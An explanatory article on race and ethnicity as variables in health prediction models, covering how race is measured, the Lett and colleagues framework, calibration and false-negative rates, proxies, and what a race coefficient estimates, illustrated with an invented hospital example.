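# Race and ethnicity as variables in machine learning on health data

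## What a race field is and how health models use it

Hospitals, insurers and research cohorts in the United States routinely keep a field for each patient's race, and usually another for ethnicity, alongside age, sex and address. Researchers use these data to build prediction models, increasingly by machine learning, in which a program fits a rule to past cases instead of following one that an expert wrote. Such a model might estimate who will need a hospital bed tonight or who is likely to die in intensive care. Its developers can give it the race field, hold the field back to check whether the model works equally well for everyone, or drop the field. They disagree about which is right, and some of the disagreement stems from what the field records.

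Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and US categories do not fit other countries well. Gouveia, Meeks and colleagues note in *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* (2025) that Brazilians often treat race as a fluid matter of appearance, while the Dutch commonly identify ethnic groups by country of birth and do not use race.

### Race, ethnicity, ancestry and racialisation

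Race is a social classification of people, historically tied to appearance and descent, and its categories differ by country and period. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define race in *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) as a classification people devised to rank one another. Ethnicity groups people by shared culture, language or national origin. US health data often record it only as whether a person is Hispanic or Latino, though federal standards now combine that question with the one about race.

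Genetic ancestry is descent inferred from DNA. It varies continuously, and any label for it depends on how far back you look. The National Academies explained in *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) that people living in Europe today trace much of their genetic ancestry to central Asia and the Middle East only 8,000 years ago, and to Africa further back.

Racialisation is the process by which a society attaches meaning to people based on traits such as appearance, language or religion. Lett, Asabor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Conceptualizing, Contextualizing, and Operationalizing Race in Quantitative Health Sciences Research* that race matters for health only because of this process, and that researchers should treat race as a stand-in for exposure to racism.

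Patients with the same recorded race can have very different backgrounds. In an invented example, two 34-year-old women register at Halden Street Hospital, in a US city, and both tick "Black or African American", so the race field holds the same value for both. One comes from a family that has lived in the country since the time of slavery. The other grew up in Addis Ababa and moved to the United States at 29.

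The two women's DNA probably differs a good deal. Gouveia and colleagues analysed the genomes of 230,016 volunteers in *All of Us*, a large US research programme. Participants who called themselves Black or African American had on average 82.7% African ancestry, with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points, and 14.3% European ancestry. Of these participants, 483 had at least 50% European ancestry. Within each racial group, the genomes formed a gradient rather than separate clusters. Even an exact figure for "African ancestry" would hide a relevant difference between the two women, since West-Central African and East African ancestry had opposite associations with body mass index.

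Migration history matters too. *Psychological Distress Among US-Born and Non–US-Born Black or African American Adults* (Elhabashy, Adzrago and Williams, 2025) cites a figure of 11.8% for the share of Black people in the United States in 2022 who were born elsewhere. In the paper's own survey data, 22.6% of US-born Black adults had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 17.4% of those born abroad.

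The contrast is sharper in childbirth. Braveman, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *African immigrants' favorable preterm birth rates challenge genetic etiology*, compared rates of preterm birth (delivery before 37 weeks) across 1.4 million California birth records. The rate was 10.1% for Black women born in the United States, 8.4% for Black women born in the Caribbean, 6.2% for those born in Africa and 5.7% for US-born White women. After adjustment for age, education, insurance, neighbourhood poverty and several other factors, African-born women's risk was no different from White women's, while US-born Black women still had about one and a half times that risk. Pooling the three Black groups gives a rate of roughly 9.7%. A model given only the category "Black" would predict a rate near that, which is close for US-born Black women but more than 50% too high for African-born women.

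The reason the rates differ is less certain. Braveman and colleagues think it plausible that women who grew up where Black people are the majority experienced less racism in childhood, and they cite earlier work in which African-born women reported the least discrimination of the three Black groups. But birth records contain no measure of discrimination, and people who migrate tend to be healthier even before they move. Braveman and colleagues also argue against a genetic explanation, since African immigrants should have had higher rates if genes tied to race caused the gap. The better health of migrants slightly weakens that argument. They also cite earlier research in which the US-born daughters of immigrant Black women had lighter babies than their mothers had, a finding that is harder to explain with genes.

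Gouveia and colleagues accept that self-identified race correlates with genetic ancestry, but call it a poor proxy (a measured variable used in place of an unmeasured one). In their data, 93.4% of the genetic variance lay within racial and ethnic groups. The US National Human Genome Research Institute, in *The Big Picture*, also considers race and ethnicity neither valid nor reliable as proxies for ancestry. The National Academies found no consensus among scientists on whether race is "biologically meaningless", or on whether it belongs in study design or medical decisions.

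### The concept, the measure and the stored variable

Much of the confusion about race comes from using one word for a concept, its measurement, and the recorded value. The National Academies explain the difference with body weight. As a concept, weight is the force that gravity exerts on a body. A nurse can measure it by putting the patient on a scale or by asking. The record then holds a number, in pounds or kilograms. Few people bother to separate the three for weight, because when the patient's guess and the scale disagree, people trust the scale.

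No instrument measures race the way a scale measures weight. The concept being measured might be how people see themselves, how others see and treat them, or where their ancestors lived. The measure might be a question with a list of options, or a registration clerk's judgement based on appearance. The stored variable is a code, such as 2 for "Black or African American" or 9 for "unknown". When self-reported race and the race that a health worker assigns disagree, Lett and colleagues regard neither as more correct. Both are products of the same racialisation, but they suit different questions, because self-report is closer to a person's own identity and an observer's judgement is closer to what triggers discrimination.

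A woman from Addis Ababa may think of herself as Ethiopian first, but she ticks the nearest box, "Black or African American", and the database stores a 2. *Beyond the Boxes, Part 2*, by Smith, Martinez and colleagues, uses "Black" for a racial identity and "African American" for an ethnicity rooted in US history. By those definitions she would be Black but not African American, unlike some others who tick the same box. A model trained on the column receives only the 2, so whoever interprets its output has to work out which concept the code represents.

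Researchers often don't define race or ethnicity. *Operationalizing racialized exposures in historical research on anti-Asian racism and health* cites a review of five major journals in which only four of 329 epidemiology studies with data on race or ethnicity offered even a working definition.

### From health record to prediction

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's care. Staff keep it for treatment and billing, and researchers reuse it. Its data are stored in many linked tables of visits, diagnoses, measurements and notes, so the first step in building a model is to combine them into a single table.

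For *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) queried the EHR database for visits to three Mayo Clinic emergency departments and built a table with one row per visit. Each row had 23 inputs, the information about a patient that the model receives: age, sex, vital signs, existing illnesses, means of arrival, the complaint, and the triage level that a nurse assigns from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The last column held the label, the outcome to predict, which was admission or discharge.

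In training, the program adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels of past visits. Brown and colleagues trained their model on 620,729 visits from 2020 to 2023. They then tested it on 183,789 new visits from 2024, because a model can fit its training data very well and still fail on new patients. The last stage is deployment, when the hospital connects the model to live records and staff start to act on its output. In *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health*, Were, Li and colleagues (2025) put two stages before these, defining the model's purpose and choosing its population. They note that problems at a late stage often send developers back to an early one.

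There is as much reason to doubt the label as the inputs. Brown and colleagues counted patients under observation as admitted and left out transfers to other hospitals. Under that definition, 32.4% of their training visits ended in admission. Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, built a similar model for six hospitals of the Mount Sinai system in New York. They counted transfers as admissions and left out patients under observation in the emergency department, and their rate was 17.5%. The patients differed, but the definitions probably explain some of the gap. Under either definition, the label records what clinicians decided, so a patient who needed a bed but went home counts as a discharge.

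Halden Street's model resembles Mount Sinai's. At the end of triage, it predicts whether the patient will be admitted to an inpatient ward, so that bed managers can plan. Its inputs are age, sex, race, ZIP code, type of insurance, vital signs, triage level, complaint, means of arrival, earlier diagnoses and the number of visits in the past year. The hospital trained it on visits from 2021 to 2024 and tested it on visits from 2025. It outputs a probability of admission, and the software flags every patient at 30% or above.

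### Calibration and the false-negative rate

Two measures of performance come up often in arguments about race. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches the observed rate of the outcome. If a model is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 60% chance of going to a ward will go to one. The false-negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag.

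Suppose Halden Street's model gives only two scores, 5% and 60%, and the hospital checks it on 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5% (not flagged) | 800, of whom 40 admitted | 900, of whom 45 admitted |
| Scored 60% (flagged) | 200, of whom 120 admitted | 100, of whom 60 admitted |
| All admissions | 160 | 105 |
| Admissions the model missed | 40 | 45 |
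| False-negative rate | 25% | 43% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, since the share of patients who go to a ward matches the predicted risk in both the 5% and 60% bands. But it misses 43% of the Black patients who go to a ward, compared with 25% of the White ones, because it puts fewer Black patients in the high band. The table doesn't show whether that is unfair. Black patients at Halden Street might be younger and less ill on average, or clinicians might send home Black patients whom they would have admitted had they been White. Either could produce the same numbers. Calibration can also fail. If 90 of the 900 low-scoring Black patients had gone to a ward, their actual rate would have been 10%, not the predicted 5%.

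At a threshold of 30%, Nover and colleagues' model had a false-negative rate of 29.2%, while triage nurses, asked for a yes or no on the same patients, missed 35.2% of admissions. Brown and colleagues found that their best model systematically overestimated the chance of admission. They corrected it with Platt scaling, which adjusts the predicted probabilities using a simple curve and leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. A correction fitted to everyone at once can still leave a group miscalibrated if the model overestimates the chance for some patients and underestimates it for others. Many developers have not checked even overall calibration. Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, describe earlier admission studies as mostly neglecting it.

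A model can also be well calibrated across groups and still treat them differently. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in five language models that assign triage levels, compared women's and men's actual admission rates at each predicted level. DeepSeek-V3.1 tied for the smallest gap, at most 1.3 percentage points. But it also had the strongest directional bias of the five on counterfactual pairs, in which only the patient's gender changes.

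### The ways race enters a model

The most obvious way for a health model to use race is as an input. Nover and colleagues gave their model race along with age and sex, while Brown and colleagues used 23 inputs that did not include race. Older clinical formulas did something similar with race adjustment, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. The effect of race is harder to see in a machine-learning model, because the model can combine race with age, diagnosis or anything else in the table, and there may be no single number that shows the effect.

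Developers can also use race to check how well a model performs for different groups, even if the model never receives race as an input. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) reports such a check for a score that predicts death in intensive care. The measure was the probability that the score ranks a patient who died above one who survived. For one version of the score, it ranged from 0.829 for African American patients to 0.881 for Native American patients. Native American patients made up 0.68% of the sample, so the second figure may partly reflect chance. The grouping also illustrates a problem with stored variables. The column is headed "Ethnicity", and its values include African American, Caucasian, Hispanic and "Other/Unknown", so a Black Hispanic patient has to be recorded under only one of them.

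Finally, other data carry information about race. If Halden Street deletes race from its inputs, ZIP code and insurance remain, and in a segregated city they partly reveal it. Clinical inputs can do this too. Brown and colleagues warn that the complaint category and the means of arrival may partly encode the triage nurse's judgement. If nurses at a hospital judge Black and White patients differently, a model trained there can learn the difference without a race field. Were and colleagues caution against relying on deletion alone, which can make a model less fair when race correlates with differences in outcome that the other inputs do not capture. A hospital that stops recording race altogether also loses the grouping it would need to check whether its model is less fair.

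## The framework of Lett and colleagues

Halden Street has to decide what its race field stands for, whether it gives the field to the model or uses it only for checks. Lett and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper because many health researchers skip that decision. They were writing mostly about studies of why one group is sicker than another, and they do not discuss prediction models. Much of their advice also works for prediction, but the rest makes sense only for studying what causes a difference.

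Lett and colleagues criticize the many studies that report a gap between racial groups without linking it to anything that could have produced it. Readers then supply a cause themselves. Some turn to biological essentialism, the view that racial groups differ in health because of inborn biology, and others blame a group's culture. Lett and colleagues write that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people attributed higher rates of illness and death among Black Americans to genes, risk-taking or poor hygiene, without evidence.

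To prevent this, Lett and colleagues want researchers to say what they take race to be (conceptualisation), to connect group differences to the social conditions behind them (contextualisation), and to choose and justify a way of recording race or racism (operationalisation).

### How rarely researchers define race

In *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Utilization of Race and Ethnicity in Major Epidemiology Journals*, Martinez, Andrabi and colleagues (2022) found only four definitions of race or ethnicity in 329 epidemiology studies. They drew a random sample of 1,050 articles from 1995 to 2018 and kept the 414 that reported original research on people in the United States. Of these, 329 had data on race or ethnicity.

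The four definitions are thin, and none of them, as Martinez and colleagues report them, mentions racism. Two studies referred to the federal government's definition of ethnicity, a third called ethnicity a marker of cultural beliefs about health, and the fourth used "race/ethnicity" as a proxy for culture. That fourth study was the only one of the 329 to define race at all, and it merged race with ethnicity.

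Across the review's five periods, 246 of the 313 studies with data on race did not make clear how race was measured. One study used an observer's judgement, and none asked people what race they thought others took them to be. Only 29% of the 329 studies gave a reason for any of their choices about race or ethnicity. Practice barely changed over that time, even though all five journals say they follow guidelines that have told authors since 2004 to explain how they determined race and why it was relevant.

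The review covers epidemiology, so the rate among developers of prediction models could be better or worse. *Bias in medical AI* gives some reason to expect the same habit among those developers. It says that adjusting for race without knowing what race represents is accepted practice, and warns that this matters more with AI methods, where predictive performance tends to take priority over understanding.

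In most of the studies that Martinez and colleagues read, race was only a control variable. The epidemiologist Camara Jones had objected to this two decades earlier. In *"Race," Racism, and the Practice of Epidemiology* (2001), Jones imagines a city where a disease is twice as common on the east side as on the west. An epidemiologist could look for the reason, or adjust for side of the city and study something else. Jones writes that most would look for the reason, because so large a gap is a clue, but that they usually adjust when the gap is between races.

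Jones was commenting on an essay by Jay Kaufman and Richard Cooper, who had written that adjusting for race may be valid when estimating the effect of another factor. Kaufman and Cooper (2001) replied, in *Kaufman and Cooper Respond to "'Race,' Racism, and the Practice of Epidemiology"*, that they had only meant to assess the technical limits of common methods. The two positions are compatible, since an adjustment can be technically sound and still leave the difference between racial groups unexplained. Similarly, a prediction model with race as an input uses the difference between groups to improve its predictions, and nobody needs to find out why the difference exists.

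### Conceptualisation: race as a proxy for exposure to racism

Lett and colleagues cite a commentary on machine learning for their central claim, that race is a proxy for exposure to systemic racism. In that commentary, *Teaching Yourself about Structural Racism Will Improve Your Machine Learning*, Robinson, Renson and Naimi (2020) argued that anyone who does machine learning on health should study structural racism, because almost all health research needs that knowledge for its findings to hold for people outside the original data. Even this commentary had a partly causal setting, since it appeared in the journal *Biostatistics* in a series that Harvard Medical School describes as being about machine learning for causal inference.

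The point about generalising applies to prediction. At Halden Street, a patient's race may help predict admission because of how segregated the city is or which clinics have closed. A hospital in another state uses the same race codes but has a different local history, so a rule that Halden Street's model learned from those codes may fail there.

Jones had put the proxy claim more strongly, calling recorded race "an excellent measure of exposure to racism" because the race in a dataset is the same race that a police officer or a teacher notices. Jones counts as Black in the United States, but says she would be White in Brazil and "colored" in South Africa. She thought that if she stayed long enough in any of these countries, her health would probably come to match that of the group people there assigned her to, even though her genes would be the same. This is a thought experiment, but it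 fits the finding that US-born daughters of Black immigrants had babies with lower birth weights than their mothers' babies.

Systemic racism has no agreed definition. Lett and colleagues use the term for all forms of racism together. They divide it into individual racism, which is internalised or interpersonal, and structural racism, which includes institutional racism. The table adds an invented example of how each form could affect the data at Halden Street.

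| Form | Meaning | Possible effect on Halden Street's data |
|---|---|---|
| Internalised | A person absorbs society's low view of their group, or comes to expect discrimination | A patient who expects a dismissive reception delays coming and arrives sicker |
| Interpersonal | One person treats another worse because of race | A nurse underrates a patient's pain and assigns a less urgent triage level |
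| Institutional | The policies or practices of institutions produce racial inequality | A health system closes a clinic in a mostly Black district, and its patients make more emergency visits |
| Structural | Norms, laws and policies, past and present, add up across a whole society | Decades of refused mortgages leave some ZIP codes poorer and less healthy |

Institutional racism can exist within a single school, company or health system, whereas structural racism belongs to a whole society and includes the lasting effects of old policies. One such policy is redlining, the practice of refusing loans in non-White neighbourhoods, which began in the 1930s. However, in *Structural racism theory, measurement, and methods*, Wien, Miller and Kramer (2023) reviewed 138 articles and found that researchers have often used the two terms interchangeably. Some of the researchers they describe use no hierarchy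 of levels and treat structural racism as the rules that connect institutions.

One item in the taxonomy is more speculative than the rest. Under structural racism, Lett and colleagues list epigenetic changes (changes in how genes work that leave the DNA sequence the same) resulting from trauma before conception or in the womb. The title of the review they cite for this calls the role of epigenetics "putative".

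They also point researchers to existing theories. According to fundamental cause theory, unequal income and housing cause disease because they limit access to whatever protects health. Ecosocial theory describes how discrimination comes to affect the body, for instance through deprivation. A developer at Halden Street who accepted it would see blood pressure as an input shaped partly by social history. Under the Public Health Critical Race Praxis, which centres on racism's role in creating social hierarchy, research that leaves the hierarchy unchallenged is counterproductive. That is a judgement about what research is for, and data from Halden Street could not confirm or refute it.

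The choice of concept affects how people interpret a model's output, but the program finds the same rule whether the documentation describes race as biology or as exposure to racism. Suppose a doctor sees "race: Black" listed among the reasons for a low predicted chance of admission. A doctor who takes race to be biology may conclude that Black patients need beds less often. One who takes it to be exposure to racism has reason to distrust the label, because clinicians decide whom to admit.

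So the advice to state a concept also applies to prediction, and following it takes a developer a few sentences. Which concept the developer states matters less. Halden Street could write that the field records the box a patient ticked at registration, that it correlates with admission, and that the developers make no claim about why. This would be enough for an accurate model. Calling the field a "proxy for exposure to racism" adds a causal claim, and a disputed one.

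### Contextualisation: insurance, education and income as mediators

Researchers often measure a racial gap, adjust for insurance, education and income, and report what remains as the independent effect of race. Lett and colleagues object that this treats race as a fixed trait that harms health by itself. If race stands for exposure to racism, these three factors are mediators, meaning they lie on the path from the exposure to the outcome.

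Suppose that in Halden Street's city, 30 of every 1,000 Black adults and 20 of every 1,000 White adults go into hospital with heart failure each year, a gap of 10. Among people with the same kind of insurance, the gap is 6. A conventional paper would report an independent effect of race of 6 per 1,000 and not discuss insurance further. Lett and colleagues would give equal attention to the other 4. On their account, racism leads to worse insurance, which leads to more heart failure, so insurance is a place to intervene. They would attribute the remaining 6 to parts of systemic racism that the study did not measure.

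The arithmetic is less certain than it looks because poor health can make people lose their jobs, and with them their insurance. In that case, some of the 4 reflects the effect of health on insurance rather than the reverse. According to Jones, Kaufman and Cooper gave a low rating to analyses that try to separate a direct biological effect of race from its indirect effects through social variables.

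Attributing the remaining 6 to racism raises a different problem. If every unexplained gap counts as unmeasured racism, no result could show that anything else was involved. In the blog post *Advancing the Scientific Study of Structural Racism* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers racism a framework rather than a theory, one that can explain anything, as Marxism and neoclassical economics can. He still sees such frameworks as useful ways of doing science. But if racism is such a framework, attributing the 6 to it is a starting assumption of the analysis, and a researcher who wants evidence for that assumption has to measure the suspected pathway.

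Lett and colleagues ask researchers to measure and pay more attention to conditions beyond the individual, such as residential segregation, access to food and green space, and distance from sources of pollution. They also ask researchers to consider intersectionality, the idea that racism interacts with sexism, poverty and other disadvantages, so that their combined effect is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

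An admission model's accuracy does not depend on whether an input is a mediator or some other correlate. The model uses insurance because it helps predict the label, so a heavily weighted input is not necessarily a good target for intervention. If doctors at Halden Street sent uninsured patients home with illnesses for which they admitted insured patients, the model would give uninsured patients low scores, which a careless reader could mistake for a sign of good health. Insuring everyone might then raise admissions, but the hospital would need a causal study to predict that.

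The habit of asking how each input came to be related to the label does transfer. Halden Street could also follow the advice to add neighbourhood data by linking ZIP codes to US Census Bureau figures. Accuracy might improve only slightly, since the model already has the ZIP code, but the new columns could help with places that few patients come from. They would describe conditions in a neighbourhood but not how those conditions came about. Wien and colleagues relay a complaint that census variables are "insipid proxies" for structural racism, because they let researchers blame neighbourhood poverty and ignore discriminatory housing markets and underfunded schools.

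Estimating the effect of something as broad as structural racism is hard, and Lett and colleagues report an active debate about how to do it. They think agent-based models may suit the task better than the usual methods of causal inference. These models simulate a population of interacting people, so a researcher can change several conditions at once, such as income and food supply, and observe the effects over generations. This advice is for causal questions and doesn't help with purely predictive ones, such as how many patients will need a hospital bed tonight.

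### Operationalisation: self-reported, assigned and familial race

Lett and colleagues add "familial" race, meaning the racial history of a person's family, to self-reported race and the race that a health worker assigns. They match each to a form of racism in their taxonomy. They think self-reported race best captures internalised racism and assigned race is closer to interpersonal racism. Familial race may show exposure to structural racism over generations.

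The measures can differ for the same person. A man who calls himself multiracial may pass for White with nearly everyone he meets, and his experience of interpersonal racism would follow from how they see him. *Operationalizing racialized exposures in historical research on anti-Asian racism and health* reports that when the Census Bureau compared people's own answers with its enumerators' observations in 1970, the two agreed for more than 95% of Black and White people but only 73% of Asian and Native American people.

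Ideally, a researcher would collect all three, but Lett and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out the best way to do this, and data are scarce. *Socially-assigned race and health* notes that one large US health survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, has a question about how others see the respondent, but each state chooses whether to include it.

Recording all three measures would still not distinguish the two women who registered at Halden Street. Both call themselves Black, a nurse would see both as Black, and both come from Black families. Lett and colleagues expect race to be a more consistent proxy when the three measures agree. They agree completely for these women, yet the two families' histories with American racism are very different. Another field would help more. Jones had recommended collecting ancestry, migration history and language to allow for differences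 within racial groups. Similarly, Lett and colleagues recommend dividing people recorded as Hispanic or Latino by race, country of origin, immigrant generation and class, among other things. Without these divisions, poor Guatemalan migrant workers of largely Indigenous descent end up in the same category as wealthier and whiter Cuban Americans.

For a prediction model, the choice of race measure depends on how it will be used. To check whether nurses give Black patients less urgent triage levels, Halden Street would ideally use the race that the nurses perceived. When race is an input to the model, it matters more that the field means the same thing in training and in use. Were and colleagues warn that the quality of race data can depend on whether patients or observers supplied them. If clerks at Halden Street recorded race by sight until 2023, and patients have reported their own since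 then, the training data contain two different variables under one heading.

### Direct measures of racism

Lett and colleagues prefer that researchers measure racism rather than infer it from race. A proxy such as race always introduces measurement error, which can bias an estimated effect or make it less precise.

For interpersonal racism, Lett and colleagues name several existing questionnaires. The best known is the Everyday Discrimination Scale, on which people report how often they are treated unfairly in daily life. Others are for Indigenous people and for Asian Americans. Lett and colleagues cite a study that used the Everyday Discrimination Scale with propensity score weighting, which gives some participants more weight so that those with more and less exposure to discrimination are similar in other respects. They say the study demonstrated a causal relationship between discrimination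 and depression, cardiovascular disease and substance use disorder. That claim is too strong, because weighting balances the groups only on characteristics that the researchers measured.

Structural racism is harder to measure because no individual can report all of it. Some researchers ask people how institutions have treated them. Others catalogue discriminatory laws and policies, or combine measures of the effects of structural racism. The state racism index takes this last approach, combining Black-White segregation and economic inequality into one number for each state. Researchers have validated it as a predictor of the gap between the rates at which police fatally shoot Black and White people in each state.

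Wien and colleagues note that a measure of one policy is easy to interpret and can guide a change in that policy, but leaves out most of structural racism. Researchers can instead use statistics to find what many indicators have in common, but they must then assume that the common part is structural racism and nothing else, and the result is harder to turn into a specific reform. Most of this research is also about Black Americans, and a state index of Black-White inequality has no obvious meaning for a Native American patient. Of the 138 articles in the review, 125 covered Black populations, 34 covered Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, and 26 covered Native Americans and other Indigenous groups.

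These measures would do little for Halden Street's model as inputs. A model can use only the data the hospital has at the moment of prediction, and patients don't fill in discrimination questionnaires during triage. The hospital could easily look up the state racism index, but nearly all its patients live in one state, so the value would be the same in almost every row, for Black and White patients alike, and the model could learn nothing from it. The index might be of some use in a model that covers hospitals in many states.

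A poor proxy also does less harm in prediction than in causal research. In a study of how racism affects health, coding the woman from Addis Ababa as exposed since birth distorts the estimate. A prediction model can still be right on average across patients coded "Black" if new patients resemble those in the training data. This holds even if the model is wrong for African-born women, as with preterm birth.

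Direct measures become useful again when the hospital evaluates the model. For studies that collect new data, Lett and colleagues give the example of a randomised trial of palliative care referral for patients with kidney failure. They suggest surveying participants about their experiences of interpersonal racism to find out for whom the referral works. Halden Street could do the same if it tested its model by showing the flags to bed managers on randomly chosen days. For studies of places, their example is an evaluation of mask mandates that includes a measure of segregation in each census tract or block group.

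### Advice on existing data and analysis

Most developers work with records that a hospital has already collected, as Halden Street's did. With such data, Lett and colleagues advise researchers to discuss the errors that broad categories may cause and to consider which unmeasured parts of racism might explain a remaining gap. They also suggest adding public data, for example by using a national health survey to estimate food security by state and race. They acknowledge that most of these sources are national, so state figures may be rough.

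Lett and colleagues advise against merging small groups where possible, and write that folding Indigenous groups into "Other" contributes to "statistical genocide". If researchers must merge groups in the main analysis because the sample is small, they should still report outcomes for each group separately. Halden Street can report its false-negative rates this way, but in a group with only a dozen admissions, one missed patient moves the rate by about eight percentage points.

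Lett and colleagues also recommend against making White people the default reference group. In a regression, a formula that adds up a weight for each input, the weights for race usually measure how far each group differs from one chosen category, the reference group. Martinez and colleagues found 64 coding schemes that used White as this category. Lett and colleagues suggest that researchers consider comparing with the whole population, or with another group if the question calls for it, and explain their choice.

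In an ordinary regression, changing the reference group changes the weights but not the predictions. Many machine-learning methods, however, shrink the weights towards zero to avoid fitting noise, and the choice of reference then affects the predictions too. Suppose the admission rate is 20% for White patients, 30% for a small group and 22% overall, and that shrinkage halves every weight. With White patients as the reference, the small group's difference of 10 points becomes 5, and the model predicts 25%. With the overall rate as the reference, a difference of 8 points becomes 4, and the model predicts 26%. The default reference, White patients, thus pulls the small group's prediction towards the White rate. *Regression with race-modifiers* proposes a coding scheme, "abundance-based constraints", that compares every group with an average weighted by group size, and reports that its benefits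 extend to methods with shrinkage. Models built from decision trees have no reference category, so the choice arises only when someone reports their results.

Lett and colleagues also call for Black, Latine and Indigenous scholars in leading research roles, and for paid consultants from the communities under study. These recommendations apply whether the research aims to explain or to predict.

Lett and colleagues never say whether a prediction model should use race as an input. The AAMC Center for Health Justice's *Measure Racism, Not Just Race* (2026) summarises more recent advice from an editorial, which is to avoid race as a predictor unless the work is explicitly about race or racism, and to use it for checking whether a sample is representative. For Halden Street, this would mean taking race out of the inputs and keeping it for checks.

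Finally, they recommend causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Recommendations for Using Causal Diagrams to Study Racial Health Disparities* (Howe, Bailey and colleagues, 2022) is devoted to the subject. To draw a diagram, researchers must specify the role that an element of racism plays in their study, which can differ from its role in other studies. For example, segregation is the exposure in a study of its effect on asthma. But it may be a confounder in a study of whether having a regular doctor prevents hospital stays, since it can affect both who has a doctor and who falls ill.

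Halden Street's developers could draw a path from racism through poor insurance and late treatment to illness, and from illness to admission, in which case a high score reflects real need. They could also draw a path from racism through the nurse's judgement to the triage level, and from there to admission, in which case a low score may reflect a nurse's mistake. The admission records are consistent with either path, and the model will be equally accurate whichever is true. To tell them apart, the hospital needs an outcome that does not depend on the decision to admit, such as deaths in the week after a visit. The hospital would have reason to doubt the label if Black patients sent home died more often than White patients sent home with the same score.

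## What a race term in a model estimates

In a regression model that predicts risk, the coefficient on race is the difference in predicted risk between two patients who have different race codes and match on every other input. Researchers often call it "the effect of race", but the same coefficient can fit more than one causal explanation equally well, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about what it means. Its size also depends on which other inputs the model includes.

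### The coefficient in a worked example

Suppose Halden Street follows its diabetes patients for a year and records who needs emergency care. It codes each patient as a member of group A or group B, and as insured or uninsured. The regression that fits the data is:

Risk (%) = 5 + 20 if uninsured + 4 if in group A

In group A, 55% of patients are uninsured, compared with 25% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
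|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if insured | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| Risk if uninsured | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| Risk across the whole group | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

The coefficient on race is 10 if the hospital leaves insurance out of the regression and 4 if it includes insurance. The other 6 points come from the difference in coverage (30% of 20). Both coefficients are valid. The 10 is the difference between everyone in group A and everyone in group B, while the 4 is the difference between people in the two groups who have the same insurance status.

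A prediction model is fitted by finding the coefficients that give the smallest errors on past patients. The race coefficient will be 4 or 10 depending on whether someone kept the insurance column, whatever the reason for group A's higher risk. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* describes treating race as a cause as a problem for inferential research, which it contrasts with descriptive and predictive research. With a predictive model, the problem arises when a doctor or a manager interprets the 4 as a reason for the higher risk. Decision-tree models have no such coefficient, but tools that divide a prediction among its inputs have the same limitation, since the share assigned to race also depends on which other columns the model has.

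### Three readings of the remaining 4 points

Each invented factor below would produce a coefficient of exactly 4 if Halden Street had not recorded it and it were equally common among a group's insured and uninsured patients.

| Unrecorded factor | Share of group A | Share of group B | Added risk for those affected | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gene variant | 15% | 5% | 40 points | 4 points |
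| Doctors dismiss the patient's symptoms | 40% | 0% | 10 points | 4 points |
| No savings | 70% | 30% | 10 points | 4 points |

If one of these were the whole explanation and the hospital added the right column, the coefficient on race would fall to zero.

Adjusting for insurance alone leaves most social differences uncontrolled, and nothing in the regression measures biology. The regression therefore can't show that the remaining difference between races is inborn, though an essentialist assumes something like this (the first row). An essentialist might be right about a particular disease, but would need to identify the gene to show it.

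Lett and colleagues would attribute the 4, like the unexplained part of the heart failure gap, to unmeasured racism, such as that in the second row. This is again a starting assumption, since the regression doesn't measure racism either.

A sceptic of both won't say what the 4 represents until someone measures its source, and suspects residual confounding, the bias that remains after adjusting for a crude measure of something. There is good evidence for that suspicion. Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, point out that Black and White people with the same income have very different wealth, so adjusting for income leaves much of the economic difference in place. Large surveys make this worse by grouping all incomes above a cutoff. In the National Health Interview Survey, for example, the top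 category was $75,000 and above, although some of the largest racial gaps in health appear among people with higher incomes. The paper also describes earlier work by Braveman on new mothers in California, in which the size of a racial gap, and even its statistical significance, depended on whether researchers used income or education and how they coded it.

Lett and colleagues have a fair answer to the sceptic on wealth. If discrimination in housing and lending produced the gap in savings, then savings are another mediator, a pathway through which racism acts rather than an alternative explanation. This answer works less well for other explanations. If patients in group A were older because most of them arrived in the city in an earlier wave of migration, attributing the 4 to racism would be wrong.

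### Whether race can be a cause

A more basic objection is that race cannot have an effect in the usual statistical sense, which is the difference between what happens to a person with a treatment and what would have happened to the same person without it. The statistician Paul Holland concluded in 1986 that an attribute cannot be a cause in this sense, since a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) quote Holland's slogan, "No causation without manipulation". They add that almost everything about a person, including schooling and insurance, comes after race, so adjusting for these factors can remove part of the effect under study. They also note that racial categories are unstable.

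Researchers can't change a person's race, but they can study how people respond to the race they perceive. In a hiring experiment, they can change the name on an applicant's résumé. In a health experiment, they give clinicians fictitious patients who differ only in stated race and compare the diagnoses. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) generalises this idea by treating race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, name, neighbourhood and dialect, some of which researchers can vary. It proposes two designs. In one, researchers show people a racial cue and measure the response. In the other, they compare members of the same group who differ in one element. Some surnames make good cues because they are closely associated with race. According to the slides, about 90% of people named Washington are Black and 98% of people named Yoder are White. How much an element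 matters varies by place. The slides cite research in which skin tone explained more economic variation than racial category did in Haiti, while the categories played a larger role in Guatemala.

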